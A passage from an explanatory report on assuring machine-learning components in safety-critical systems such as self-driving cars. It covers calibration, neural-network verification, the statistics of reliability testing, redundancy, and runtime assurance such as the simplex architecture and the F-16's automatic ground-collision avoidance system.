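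Angelopoulos and Bates describe a method for *abstention*, in which the component answers only when its confidence is above some level. For each possible level, engineers calculate a cautious upper estimate of the error rate among the answers the component would give, then choose a level at which that estimate is acceptable. To be 90 per cent sure that the error rate is below *a*, they need about 2.3/*a* confident answers with no mistakes. That is 2,300 images for an error rate of 0.1 per cent, which a small team could label, and 2.3 billion for a rate of 10⁻⁹.

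Consecutive images from a car's camera are nearly identical, so they aren't separate pieces of evidence. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026), which calculates a lower limit on a car's distance from obstacles, therefore treats a whole driving session as one example and uses the worst moment in it. This makes a billion examples much harder to collect. A large fleet could probably record a billion images, since one camera taking ten a second would need about 28,000 hours. But if each session lasted an hour, a fleet of 10,000 cars driving ten hours a day would need 27 years to collect a billion sessions, and the roads and the software would have changed by then.

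Developers can claim lower error rates from less data if they assume that errors follow a particular distribution, such as a bell curve, and extrapolate. The claim then depends on that assumption holding where they have no observations.

So abstention can't close the gap by itself, and the National Academies' claim that a component "can guarantee a sufficiently lower error" is too strong for targets anywhere near 10⁻⁹. Abstention could plausibly cut a detector's error from 3 per cent to 0.1 per cent on the images it answers, if the car can handle the remaining images in some other way. The rest of the reduction would have to come from the fallback and other safeguards. Frequent abstention is also a problem because the car can't slow down for every alarm. A detector that processes ten images a second and abstains on one in a hundred would raise an alarm every ten seconds on average.

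### Tumours, traffic and people at the kerb

So far this section has discussed components that predict a label, but most safety-critical systems predict something more complicated. The National Academies give three examples: the location, shape and volume of a tumour, the speed and volume of traffic at every point in a road network, and the future paths of everyone around a car. In each case, the parts of the prediction depend on one another, and separate probabilities for each part don't capture that dependence.

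Suppose a scan has 100 pixels at the edge of a tumour, each with a 50 per cent probability of being diseased. If the pixels are independent, about 40 to 60 of them are diseased. If they belong to a single patch of doubtful tissue, either all of them are diseased or none are. A surgeon would want to know which case applies, but can't tell from the pixel probabilities because they are the same in both. Traffic predictions have the same problem on a larger scale, because a jam at one junction spreads to neighbouring junctions.

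A pragmatic approach is to describe the uncertainty with a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in several dimensions, but the Academies warn that it often fits poorly. For example, a person standing at the kerb will either wait or cross. A single bell curve for her position in three seconds' time would be centred between the two outcomes, perhaps a metre into the road, where she is least likely to be.

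The Academies call for a general way to represent uncertainty over complex predictions in Research Gap 6, and for a general way to calibrate it in Gap 7. They call current calibration of such predictions ad hoc. This seems a little harsh on conformal prediction, which they mention only as a way of producing sets of labels. It works with any score that engineers can compute, and the tutorial by Angelopoulos and Bates, from which the Academies took their illustration, includes a worked example on images of gut polyps. A network gives each pixel a probability of being diseased, and the method sets the cut-off above which a pixel counts as diseased, so that the predicted region misses at most 10 per cent of the diseased pixels on average. With 1,000 calibration images, engineers lower the cut-off until the average miss on those images is 9.91 per cent, because the guarantee requires a small margin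 below 10 per cent.

Choosing the score is still the hard part. With an average miss of 10 per cent, the network could find nine polyps perfectly and miss the tenth entirely, which is probably worse for patients than missing a thin margin of each. Conformal prediction closes much of Gap 7 for fixed conditions but leaves Gap 6 open, because someone still has to decide what counts as a bad error for each problem.

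Predicting a path is harder because the prediction has to hold at every moment. A five-second path sampled ten times a second has 50 positions. To be 99 per cent sure of the whole path, a cautious engineer could divide the 1 per cent allowance for error equally among them. Each position then gets 0.02 per cent, which raises the minimum number of calibration paths from 99 to 4,999. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) points out that dividing the allowance this way can make the predicted regions far too wide, and instead uses an existing method that gives each path a single score.

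*Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) tests such methods on a predictor that estimates where vehicles on a motorway will be up to five seconds ahead and draws an ellipse around each estimated position. The ellipses were meant to contain the true position 95 per cent of the time. For two versions of the predictor, the actual rates differed noticeably from that target before conformal calibration and closely matched it afterwards. Even at the target rate, one position in twenty falls outside the ellipse, and motorway traffic is much more orderly than city traffic.

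Other researchers use the regions to plan movement. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) measures how far a robot's real path strays from the one that a simplified model predicts, then keeps planned paths at least that much further from obstacles. The guarantee applies to new planning problems of the same sort as those used for calibration. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) adapts the intervals to different driving scenarios and adds a second component that identifies which stretches of a predicted path are reliable. The paper leaves use in planning and in real time to future work.

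Path prediction has an advantage over most other tasks because the correct answer arrives within seconds. The National Academies note that a system can compare its prediction with what the pedestrian did and adjust its calibration as it goes. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) includes a planner that adjusts its safety margins this way among moving obstacles. Under a simple rule, a system would widen its prediction regions after each miss and narrow them slightly after each success. This brings the long-run error rate close to its target even if conditions drift, but because the rule reacts to misses, it offers little protection at the moment conditions change.

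## What can be proved or tested before deployment?

Developers can prove that a learned component behaves correctly for every input in some set, or they can test it on a sample of inputs. Proofs now work well for small networks that control machines, but for networks that process camera images, they mostly cover tiny changes to single images. Tests can cover a whole car, but to show a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by testing alone, developers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure. Each way of shortening the test adds an assumption that is hard to check.

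### Proving a property of two neurons

*Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a component satisfies a stated property for every input in a defined set. A toy network is enough to show the steps. It decides how hard the braking car brakes for a person ahead, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Its only input, x, is the person's distance in metres from the middle of the car's path, positive to the right and negative to the left. Each of its two neurons replaces negative numbers with zero, an operation called a *ReLU*:

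first neuron = max(0, x)

second neuron = max(0, −x)

braking = 1 − 0.4 × first neuron − 0.4 × second neuron

Suppose the engineers require braking of at least 0.5 for anyone within a metre of the middle (x from −1 to 1). A verifier, the program that searches for a proof, starts by bounding the outputs of each layer. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so braking is at least 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. That bound is too low to prove the requirement, but it doesn't disprove it either, because no x makes both outputs equal 1 at once.

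The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. If x is zero or more, the second neuron is 0 and braking is at least 0.6. If x is zero or less, the first neuron is 0 and braking is again at least 0.6. Both cases meet the requirement, so the proof is complete. If the engineers had required 0.7, the verifier would have found a counterexample at x = 1, where braking is 0.6.

Each neuron that could be either zero or positive can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 such neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Modern verifiers avoid most of the splitting into cases by recording how each neuron depends on the input. In the toy network, the first neuron never exceeds (1 + x) ÷ 2 and the second never exceeds (1 − x) ÷ 2. These limits add up to 1 for every x, so the verifier can show that braking is at least 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.6 without splitting into cases.

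### From aircraft to image classifiers

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified networks of practical interest with a tool called Reluplex, which splits cases only when it has to. They tested it on 45 experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has 300 neurons, takes five numbers that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and outputs advice to make a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn. One property requires that the network never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

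Some of the original proofs took days, and some never finished. The networks are now a standard problem in VNN-COMP, a yearly contest for verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools answered all 186 questions about the networks within the limit of 116 seconds each, giving 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Counterexamples are useful too, because they show engineers exact situations in which a network breaks the rule.

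The main track had 3,373 questions, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 93.8 per cent. Vibecheck, which developers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI programming assistant, came second with 3,108. The overall percentages slightly overstate how well the tools perform, since almost a third of the questions concern tiny text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. Results for other networks vary much more.

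| Networks | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Power-grid operation | 4,000 to 680,000 | 68 of 69 |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Image classifiers for 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

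The traffic-sign result is worse than it looks. All 36 answers are counterexamples, and no tool proved a single property of these classifiers.

### Is verification still orders of magnitude behind?

The National Academies judge verification to be "orders of magnitude behind" the best perception models, based on the 2023 competition, in which most problems used small images. In 2026 the largest network in the contest was VGGNet-16, which works on full-sized photographs. CoCa, the classifier with the highest ImageNet score mentioned earlier, has about 2.1 billion parameters. That is 15 times as many as VGGNet-16, so the gap in parameter count is about one order of magnitude.

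Size is a poor guide to difficulty, though. The two vision transformers in the table are about 2,000 times smaller than VGGNet-16, yet the winner failed on 77 of 200 questions about them. Transformers combine their inputs in more complicated ways than older networks do, and CoCa is a transformer with roughly 28,000 times as many parameters as the larger of these two. The contest also includes bigger networks with transformer parts, but their input is only four or five numbers rather than a picture. A detector that has to run on a car's computer is probably much smaller than CoCa, but the judgement still holds by a wide margin for transformers that classify pictures.

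The networks that researchers can verify are also less accurate. The two vision transformers get only about 60 per cent of ordinary test pictures right, with just ten categories to choose from. Other networks in the contest were trained with methods designed to make proofs easier. One of them gets 83.5 per cent of pictures from the same ten categories right, and researchers could prove that 66.0 per cent stay right if every pixel changes by up to two brightness levels out of 255. A similar network gets 57.2 per cent right, and researchers could prove that 35.5 per cent stay right for changes of up to eight levels.

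Unlike perception networks, the networks that control aircraft and power grids have inputs with a physical meaning, so engineers can write a rule for a whole region of speeds or loads. The contest also included 12 questions about control tasks in which the property had to hold for every possible state of the system, and α,β-CROWN answered all of them. The Academies' judgement is about perception, and a developer whose learned component takes six numbers instead of three million has a much better chance of proving that it meets such a rule.

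### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers are programs and have bugs too. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. Another tool, ACT, returned proofs for all 200 questions about vision transformers, 77 more than the winner. Those proofs may be correct, but the contest was unlikely to expose a mistake because the designers of those questions had removed nearly all the pictures with counterexamples.

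Rounding causes a subtler problem, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while computers round them. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small margin, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026, but they acknowledge that results very close to a limit can still depend on how the computer runs the network. A carmaker would therefore have to show that its proof applies to the network as it runs in the car. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

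### Why rain is not a small pixel change

A typical proof about an image classifier starts from one picture and lets every pixel change slightly. For the vision transformers, the limit was 1/255, one step of brightness in an ordinary digital image. Each of the picture's 3,072 numbers can then go down a step, stay the same or go up a step, which gives 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, versions. A successful proof covers all of these versions, which look the same to a person.

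The car's next camera image is probably outside the set the proof covers, because the pedestrian has moved by a few pixels. Dusk might darken a mid-grey pixel by 64 steps, from 128 to 64. Engineers can't solve this by raising the allowance to 64, because the set would then include pictures in which the person has faded into the background, and no sensible detector would pass. New kinds of object are even harder to cover, because someone has to supply the picture from which the proof starts. The National Academies accept that such proofs can help against attackers, but consider changes in the weather more relevant to most applications.

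They suggest training a *generative model* to learn what these changes look like. The model would take a clear picture and a few numbers describing, say, rain, and produce a rainy picture. The verifier would then treat the generative model and the detector as one long network and check every setting of the rain numbers within some range.

VNN-COMP includes a problem of this type in which the only change is slanting handwritten digits. Six tools each solved all 72 questions, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. In another problem, closer to the braking car, one network generates camera images of a vehicle at a chosen distance in varying surroundings, and a second network estimates that distance. The images are at most 64 pixels wide. The winner solved 20 of the 21 questions, 12 of them with counterexamples.

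The approach makes the set of inputs far more relevant, but the proof covers only pictures that the generative model can produce. If the model's training data had no downpours, the proof doesn't cover them. Engineers would have to compare the model's pictures with real rain, and because they could check only a sample, they would face the same coverage problems as when testing the detector.

Research Gap 8 calls for verification of larger networks and for approaches that go beyond scaling. The second seems more important, because a faster tool could prove the usual properties of a larger network and still not cover conditions such as rain. For foundation models, the Academies consider it infeasible to scale existing methods enough to provide meaningful guarantees. They call instead for a "trust but verify" approach but don't explain how it would work.

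### How many hours without a failure?

Testing avoids the need to describe rain in numbers, because engineers can drive in it. Suppose that a system fails dangerously at an average rate of p per hour, and that its failures are independent of one another. The chance of getting through n hours without one is:

chance of no failure = e^(−p × n)

To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below p, engineers need a test that a system with rate p would pass at most 5 per cent of the time. They set the chance to 0.05 and solve for n:

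n = ln(20) ÷ p ≈ 3 ÷ p

For 10⁻⁹ per hour this gives 3 billion hours. One car running day and night would take about 342,000 years.

| Rate to show | Hours without failure | One system, nonstop | 1,000 systems, nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour (deaths on US roads) | 7.5 million | 860 years | 10 months |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

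These figures are optimistic because they assume that no failures occur during the test. If one failure occurs, the engineers need about 4.7 ÷ p hours in total to make the same claim. A system whose true failure rate is exactly on target would pass the failure-free test only one time in twenty. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing, a system would need a failure rate about one-sixtieth of the target.

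Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied it to cars in *Driving to Safety*. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

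All of this assumes that the conditions and the software stay the same. Strictly, retraining the detector restarts the count, because the earlier evidence came from a network the car no longer uses.

### Simulation, rare events and staged release

A developer with 100,000 simulated cars running at ten times normal speed could complete 3 billion hours in about four months, but the result would apply only to the simulator. In Song and colleagues' drone experiments, the learned policy finished the track every time in simulation but only 85 per cent of the time in reality. When the target failure rate is very low, even small omissions from the simulator matter. Suppose that one real hour in a million contains something the simulator lacks, such as glare from a wet tram rail, and the car fails in one of every hundred such hours. Those failures alone would amount to 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the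 target, and running more simulated hours would never reveal them.

*Rare-event sampling* saves effort by concentrating on dangerous situations. For one hazard:

failures per hour = encounters per hour × failures per encounter

If a child runs into the road once in 100,000 hours of driving, the car can fail in one of every 10,000 such encounters and still meet the target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for this hazard. By the rule of three, 30,000 simulated encounters without a failure would show that. A small company could run these in a week, instead of needing 3 billion hours of driving.

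The developer now has to know how often children run into the road. About 10 million hours of recorded driving would contain around 100 cases, enough to estimate the frequency to within 20 per cent. The simulated children must also show the same behaviours as real ones, in the same proportions. The engineers have to repeat this work for every hazard, and the overall estimate still omits any hazard that nobody listed.

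A related method, *splitting*, breaks a rare failure into steps. Engineers might find that the car comes within two seconds of a collision once in 1,000 hours, then restart the simulator many times from those moments to see how often the gap shrinks to one second, and so on. Multiplying the initial rate by the probability of each later step gives the rate of collisions. Splitting works well when a failure develops gradually. If a detector suddenly stops detecting a person in plain view, there may be no earlier step to start from.

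In a *staged release*, the developer starts with a few cars in easy conditions and expands as the record grows, as Waymo has done with its driverless taxis. The hours come from real driving, but the developer still needs just as many of them. After 1 million hours without a failure, the true rate could still be 3 per million hours, so the next million could plausibly bring three failures, putting people on the road at risk. The developer also has to assume that the record from easy streets carries over to harder ones, which is doubtful because the network may encounter new kinds of input there.

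Of the three methods, rare-event sampling saves the most testing for known hazards, and only staged release can reveal unknown ones. It makes sense for a developer to use both, but neither provides direct evidence of a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour.

### What should engineers measure?

The National Academies distinguish *learner-centric* evaluation, which assesses the model and the algorithm that produced it, from *application-centric* evaluation, which assesses the whole system in the setting where people use it. They combine this distinction with three qualities. *Reliability* means working well in expected conditions, *robustness* means continuing to work when conditions differ somewhat, and *resilience* means coping with or recovering from the unexpected. The table applies these terms to the braking car.

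| Quality | Learner-centric example | Application-centric example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Share of people found in clear test images | Stops for a dummy on a dry track |
| Robustness | Share found in slightly blurred images | Stops with drizzle on the lens |
| Resilience | Response to a vehicle absent from training | Reaches a safe stop after the camera fails |

According to the Academies, machine learning researchers have concentrated on the reliability of models, have recently begun to work on robustness, and have mostly not studied resilience. The Academies call application-centric evaluation "largely a green field". This is a little unfair to carmakers, who have tested complete vehicles on tracks for decades. But carmakers lack a way to decide how many track tests a learned detector needs, or which tests to repeat after engineers retrain it.

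In Research Gap 9, the Academies call for application-centric methods that cover development, integration and operation. Their example of good practice is HELM, a test suite that scores language models on seven measures, including accuracy, calibration and speed, and shows how the scores relate to one another. HELM illustrates looking beyond accuracy, but it evaluates models alone, and the Academies think language models aren't ready for safety-critical use, so it doesn't help with this gap.

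Research Gap 10 calls for metrics and guardrails for particular variables, scenarios and tasks, because general scores are usually not enough to judge safety. For the braking car, a specific metric might be how often the detector misses the same person for more than half a second at night. That relates directly to stopping distance, unlike an average over test images. The Academies also argue that meaningful safety metrics for the model itself are nearly impossible, because the system can't detect when it has left its intended conditions. This seems too strong, because engineers can measure the half-second misses in stated conditions, then separately measure how often the car detects that it has left them.

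### Monitoring after release

Because tests before release leave many questions unanswered, developers have to keep measuring systems after deployment. The National Academies found little about how to do this in research, standards or engineering practice. In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its own review, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The review also found that best practices and proven methods were still at an early stage, so this part of Gap 9 remained open.

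Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure runs consistently, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what wider effects it has. When NIST announced the report, it stressed that AI systems vary in unpredictable ways. The report is mainly about generative AI, which can respond differently to the same request, but Rao and colleagues consider their concepts relevant to other machine learning too. Such variation is less of a concern for the car's pedestrian detector, which normally gives the same output for the same image.

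Several of the obstacles they list apply directly, including the lack of *ground truth*, the correct answers needed to check a system. If the detector misses a woman at the kerb and she steps back, the car's log will show an empty pavement. The developer will learn of the error only from another source, such as radar or people who review the recordings.

Another obstacle is deciding what counts as normal and how large a deviation should trigger action. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive ten hours a day and match the present US death rate:

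1,000 × 10 × 365 × 4 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 1.5 deaths a year

If an update doubled the risk, the developer would expect about three deaths a year. Three or more would also occur in almost one year in five even if the risk had not changed, though. To notice the problem sooner, the developer has to monitor more common events, such as emergency braking or near misses, and assume that they rise and fall with deaths. But an update that made the detector miss more people could reduce emergency braking, and the fleet would appear safer.

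Workshop participants also described problems that better statistics wouldn't solve. Companies have little incentive to report incidents, much of the relevant information is proprietary, and it is often unclear how to respond when a monitor detects an anomaly. A carmaker could address the last problem before release by stating which monitor readings will lead it to restrict or withdraw the cars, and who has the authority to decide.

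## How can a system be safe when its learned parts are unreliable?

A system can be much safer than its learned parts if its other parts fail for different reasons, or if a simpler controller can take over in time. The National Academies recommend extra sensors, fault detection, guardrails and cautious behaviour. They say very little about *runtime assurance*, which means monitoring a system in operation and switching to a trusted fallback before it leaves a safe state. Fighter aircraft already use it, and it has saved at least one unconscious pilot. It is harder to apply to a car, because a monitor that has to find pedestrians may need the same kind of learned perception it is meant to check.

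### What the National Academies recommend

*Redundancy* means having more than one way to do the same job. If fog keeps the braking car's camera from detecting the person ahead, its radar may still do so. The National Academies suggest adding radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, for cases where the camera system fails to recognize something.

They also suggest fault detection. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes two common checks: whether each part is still sending its regular signal, and whether its readings are within a reasonable range. These checks would catch a dead camera but not a detector that misses a pedestrian, because the detector's output still arrives on time and within range. To find that error, the car needs a second source of information, such as a radar that detects something solid where the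 camera reports an empty road.

A *guardrail* is a control outside the learned component that prevents unsafe actions. For example, a device could limit a car to 50 km/h whatever speed its software commands. *Safety*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine learning, illustrates the principle with Leveson's example of a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas when the pressure gets too high can make even a thin-walled tank safe.

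Engineers have used control theory to put guardrails on learned controllers, but the National Academies consider most robotics problems too complex for this to work widely. They also warn that added safeguards may not fully make up for a model that gets worse or fails to recognise something. Carmakers already use a cruder guardrail by turning off automated driving features in riskier situations.

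The last recommendation is to hedge, as when a car slows down and moves closer to an object that it can't identify. The benefit is easy to calculate. Suppose the braking car takes half a second to react and can then brake at 7 m/s²:

stopping distance = 0.5 × speed + speed² ÷ (2 × 7)

The car needs 21 metres to stop at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) and 7 metres at half that speed. At the lower speed it can get three times as close to an object before it has to decide whether to stop, and by then the object is three times as tall in the camera image.

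The National Academies' engineering chapter mentions runtime monitoring once, in a list of techniques that may have to "take on more importance". The chapter doesn't explain when a monitor should intervene or what the car should do next, and none of the ten research gaps names runtime assurance. The omission is surprising because engineers have worked on the method for decades and it addresses the report's central problem.

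### Six channels that fail together

Suppose the car has six separate channels for finding people. Each misses 3 per cent of them, and the car brakes if any channel reports someone. If the misses are independent of one another, the chance that all six miss the same person is:

0.03⁶ ≈ 7.3 × 10⁻¹⁰

Six mediocre detectors would then miss fewer than one pedestrian in a billion. (If the car met two pedestrians an hour, this would be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ misses per hour.)

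Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's misses have a cause that affects all six at once, such as thick fog or a kind of vehicle that was absent from all their training data. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. The chance that all six miss someone is now at least:

0.1 × 0.03 = 0.003

That is 0.3 per cent, about four million times the figure for independent misses. Adding channels can't lower it any further.

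| Channels | All miss, if misses are independent | All miss, if a tenth share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 0.09% | 0.37% |
| 3 | 0.0027% | 0.30% |
| 6 | 0.000000073% | 0.30% |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from the second channel. For six channels to miss fewer than one person in a billion, no more than about one miss in 100 million could have a shared cause. Engineers would need hundreds of millions of recorded misses to confirm that.

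Copies of the same network are the worst case, because they share every error. Nuclear engineers face a similar problem with conventional software. *GURU* (2026), a proposal for AI agents in mission-critical engineering, cites Liu and Ma, who identify software faults shared by identical copies as the main concern about common-cause failure in digital nuclear controls. The established defence is *design diversity*, which means building the channels in different ways.

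A camera and a radar are more diverse than two cameras, since fog affects radar less. But two networks can share errors even if they use different sensors. If the people who labelled the recordings ignored scooter riders, both networks may have learned to ignore them too. The channels' outputs also have to be combined. A diagram of a typical automated vehicle in the National Academies report shows eight vision components feeding shared modules that combine the data and locate the car. Those modules may be learned as well, and an error in them can cancel the benefit of having several sensors.

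Redundancy also increases false alarms. Suppose each channel wrongly reports a person in 1 per cent of empty scenes, and all errors are independent.

| Rule for braking | People missed | False alarms in empty scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 3% | 1% |
| Any of three channels | 0.0027% | 3.0% |
| At least two of three channels | 0.26% | 0.03% |
| Any of six channels | 0.000000073% | 5.9% |

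A car that braked whenever any one of six channels detected a person would brake needlessly in about one of every 17 empty scenes, and the car behind might run into it. Requiring two of three channels to agree reduces both false alarms and missed people compared with a single channel, but it misses far more people than braking when any one of the three detects someone.

### An untrusted controller and a trusted one

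Runtime assurance accepts that the learned component will sometimes be wrong and limits what it can do. Its best-known form is the *simplex architecture*, which *GURU* traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. According to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, engineers first proposed it as a way to test new controllers safely on real machines. In the braking car, its three parts might be:

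- a learned controller, which chooses the car's speed and performs well but has no safety guarantee
- a safe controller, which only brakes in a straight line until the car stops
- a monitor, which checks ten times a second whether the safe controller could still prevent a collision, and hands over control before it is too late.

The safe controller doesn't have to drive well. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the two controllers don't need equivalent functions. Engineers can therefore keep the safe one simple enough to verify.

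Engineers also don't need to know how the learned controller works, because the safety argument allows for anything it might request. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers don't have to repeat the verification when they change the controller. This is a major advantage for learned components, which developers retrain often. The researchers still want some confidence in the main controller and treat runtime assurance as an addition to it.

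The architecture can also make testing much cheaper, because the accident rate becomes a product:

accidents per hour = dangerous actions per hour × chance that the monitor or fallback fails

If the learned controller does something dangerous once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor or fallback fails to handle one in every 1,000 of those actions, the rate of unhandled dangerous actions is 10⁻⁶ per hour. By the rule of three, engineers could support the two figures with 3,000 hours free of dangerous actions and 3,000 successful interventions. Showing 10⁻⁶ directly would take 3 million hours without an unhandled dangerous action. Engineers could produce many of the interventions on a test track by deliberately feeding the car wrong predictions, which *Safety* suggests as a way to check that a system can tolerate them.

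The multiplication is valid only if the monitor and fallback are no more likely to fail when the learned controller does. Nesti and colleagues try to ensure this by running the learned software and the safety functions under separate operating systems, kept apart by a program called a *hypervisor*. If the learned software crashes or responds too late, the safe controller can still act. They tested the design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, and report that the fallback prevented faults caused by the learned component. But both systems run on one chip, so a failure of the chip or its power supply could stop both.

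### Where to put the switching boundary

A car that is half a metre from a wall at 160 km/h hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. The monitor therefore can't simply check whether a collision has happened. It has to check whether the car is still in a state from which the safe controller can prevent one. Hobbs and colleagues call the set of such states the *safe set*. For a car approaching a stationary person, it consists of every combination of distance and speed for which:

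distance ≥ speed² ÷ (2 × maximum braking)

At 14 m/s, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs 14 metres to stop, assuming the brakes respond immediately. The monitor has to switch earlier, because the learned controller could act unsafely before the next check. If it accelerates at 3 m/s² for a tenth of a second, the car covers 1.4 metres and reaches 14.3 m/s, from which it needs another 14.6 metres to stop. The switching boundary at 14 m/s is therefore about 16 metres.

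Few systems have such a simple formula. For their pendulum, Nesti and colleagues estimated a *region of attraction*, the set of positions and speeds from which the safe controller will always bring the pendulum back to balance. Engineers can find one by looking for a quantity, similar to energy, that always decreases while the safe controller is running. If the quantity starts below a certain level, it can't rise above it, just as a marble released inside a bowl can't roll out over the rim. The method is cautious because it finds only part of the true region. For the rover, which was harder to describe in equations, the researchers used a safety envelope that can limit its speed and its distance from obstacles.

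Another approach is *reachability analysis*, which calculates every state the system could reach within a short time. If any of them is unsafe, the monitor intervenes. The calculation can require more computing power than a small machine has, especially if many quantities can vary.

The monitor can also simulate only the recovery. It predicts what would happen if the safe controller took over now, and checks that the system would avoid every forbidden state and end in a safe one, such as at rest. Hobbs and colleagues note that this handles changing surroundings better than a boundary calculated in advance, but the prediction gets less accurate further into the future.

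Engineers also have to decide when the learned controller gets control back. If the monitor returns control as soon as the car is inside the boundary, the car may switch back and forth between controllers and jolt its passengers. Some systems therefore continue the recovery until they meet a separate condition, such as coming to a complete stop.

### Control barrier functions

A monitor that does nothing until the last moment and then brakes as hard as possible is safe but unpleasant. A *control barrier function* allows a more gradual response. For the braking car, engineers can define a margin, h, which is positive while the car can still stop and zero at the limit:

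h = distance − speed² ÷ (2 × maximum braking)

They then limit how fast the margin may shrink:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The constant α sets how quickly the car may use up its margin. As h gets smaller, the permitted rate of decrease gets smaller too, so h can approach zero but never go below it. For a stationary person, the condition works out as a limit on the car's acceleration:

acceleration ≤ maximum braking × (α × h ÷ speed − 1)

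With α at 1 per second and a speed of 14 m/s, the limits are:

| Distance to the person | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 36 m | 11 m/s², more than the car can manage |
| 30 m | 16 m | 1 m/s² |
| 28 m | 14 m | 0 |
| 21 m | 7 m | −3.5 m/s², half of full braking |
| 14 m | 0 | −7 m/s², full braking |

If the learned controller commands more speed at 21 metres, the filter applies half braking instead, but if the controller is already braking harder than that, the filter changes nothing. In general, the filter chooses the permitted action closest to the commanded one. For braking alone, the formula above is enough, but if the car can also steer, the filter has to solve a small optimisation problem many times a second.

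Researchers disagree about whether barrier methods eliminate *chatter*, the rapid jumping between commands that simplex switching can cause. Hobbs and colleagues write that they do. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chatter as a problem with barrier filters, as well as the amount of computation they need, and favours simplex for machines with little computing power. Both may be right, because the barrier formula is smooth but a computer applies it in steps and to noisy measurements.

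### The F-16's automatic recovery

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The US Air Force had begun installing the system less than two years earlier.

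Hobbs and colleagues present the system as an example of runtime assurance, although its main controller is a person. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take in a recovery manoeuvre and compares that path with a digital terrain map, plus a buffer. If the path meets the buffered terrain, the system takes over from the pilot. The F-16 version has only one recovery manoeuvre, which engineers could verify in advance and pilots already knew from their training.

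The design's first priority was to do no harm, its second was not to interfere with the pilot, and its third was to prevent collisions. The system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, for example, or when a part it depends on has failed. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from their responses that pilots wouldn't regard a recovery as a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off.

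These concerns apply to cars too, since a driver can turn off an emergency brake that reacts to shadows. Test pilots trusted the F-16 system more when they knew it was 98 per cent reliable. If that means it fails in one emergency out of 50, it would cut the rate of such crashes by a factor of 50. That is a large benefit, but far from enough to make a frequently dangerous controller acceptable.

ASTM International, a standards organisation, set out the general approach for aircraft in F3269, which it revised in 2021. The standard describes how developers can use runtime assurance to bound the behaviour of functions too complex to verify in the usual way.

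The F-16 has an easier task than the braking car. The ground doesn't move, and engineers can map it in advance. The monitor needs the aircraft's position and motion, but it doesn't have to recognise anything. The F-16 also has a pilot who is competent nearly all the time.

### When the monitor is wrong too

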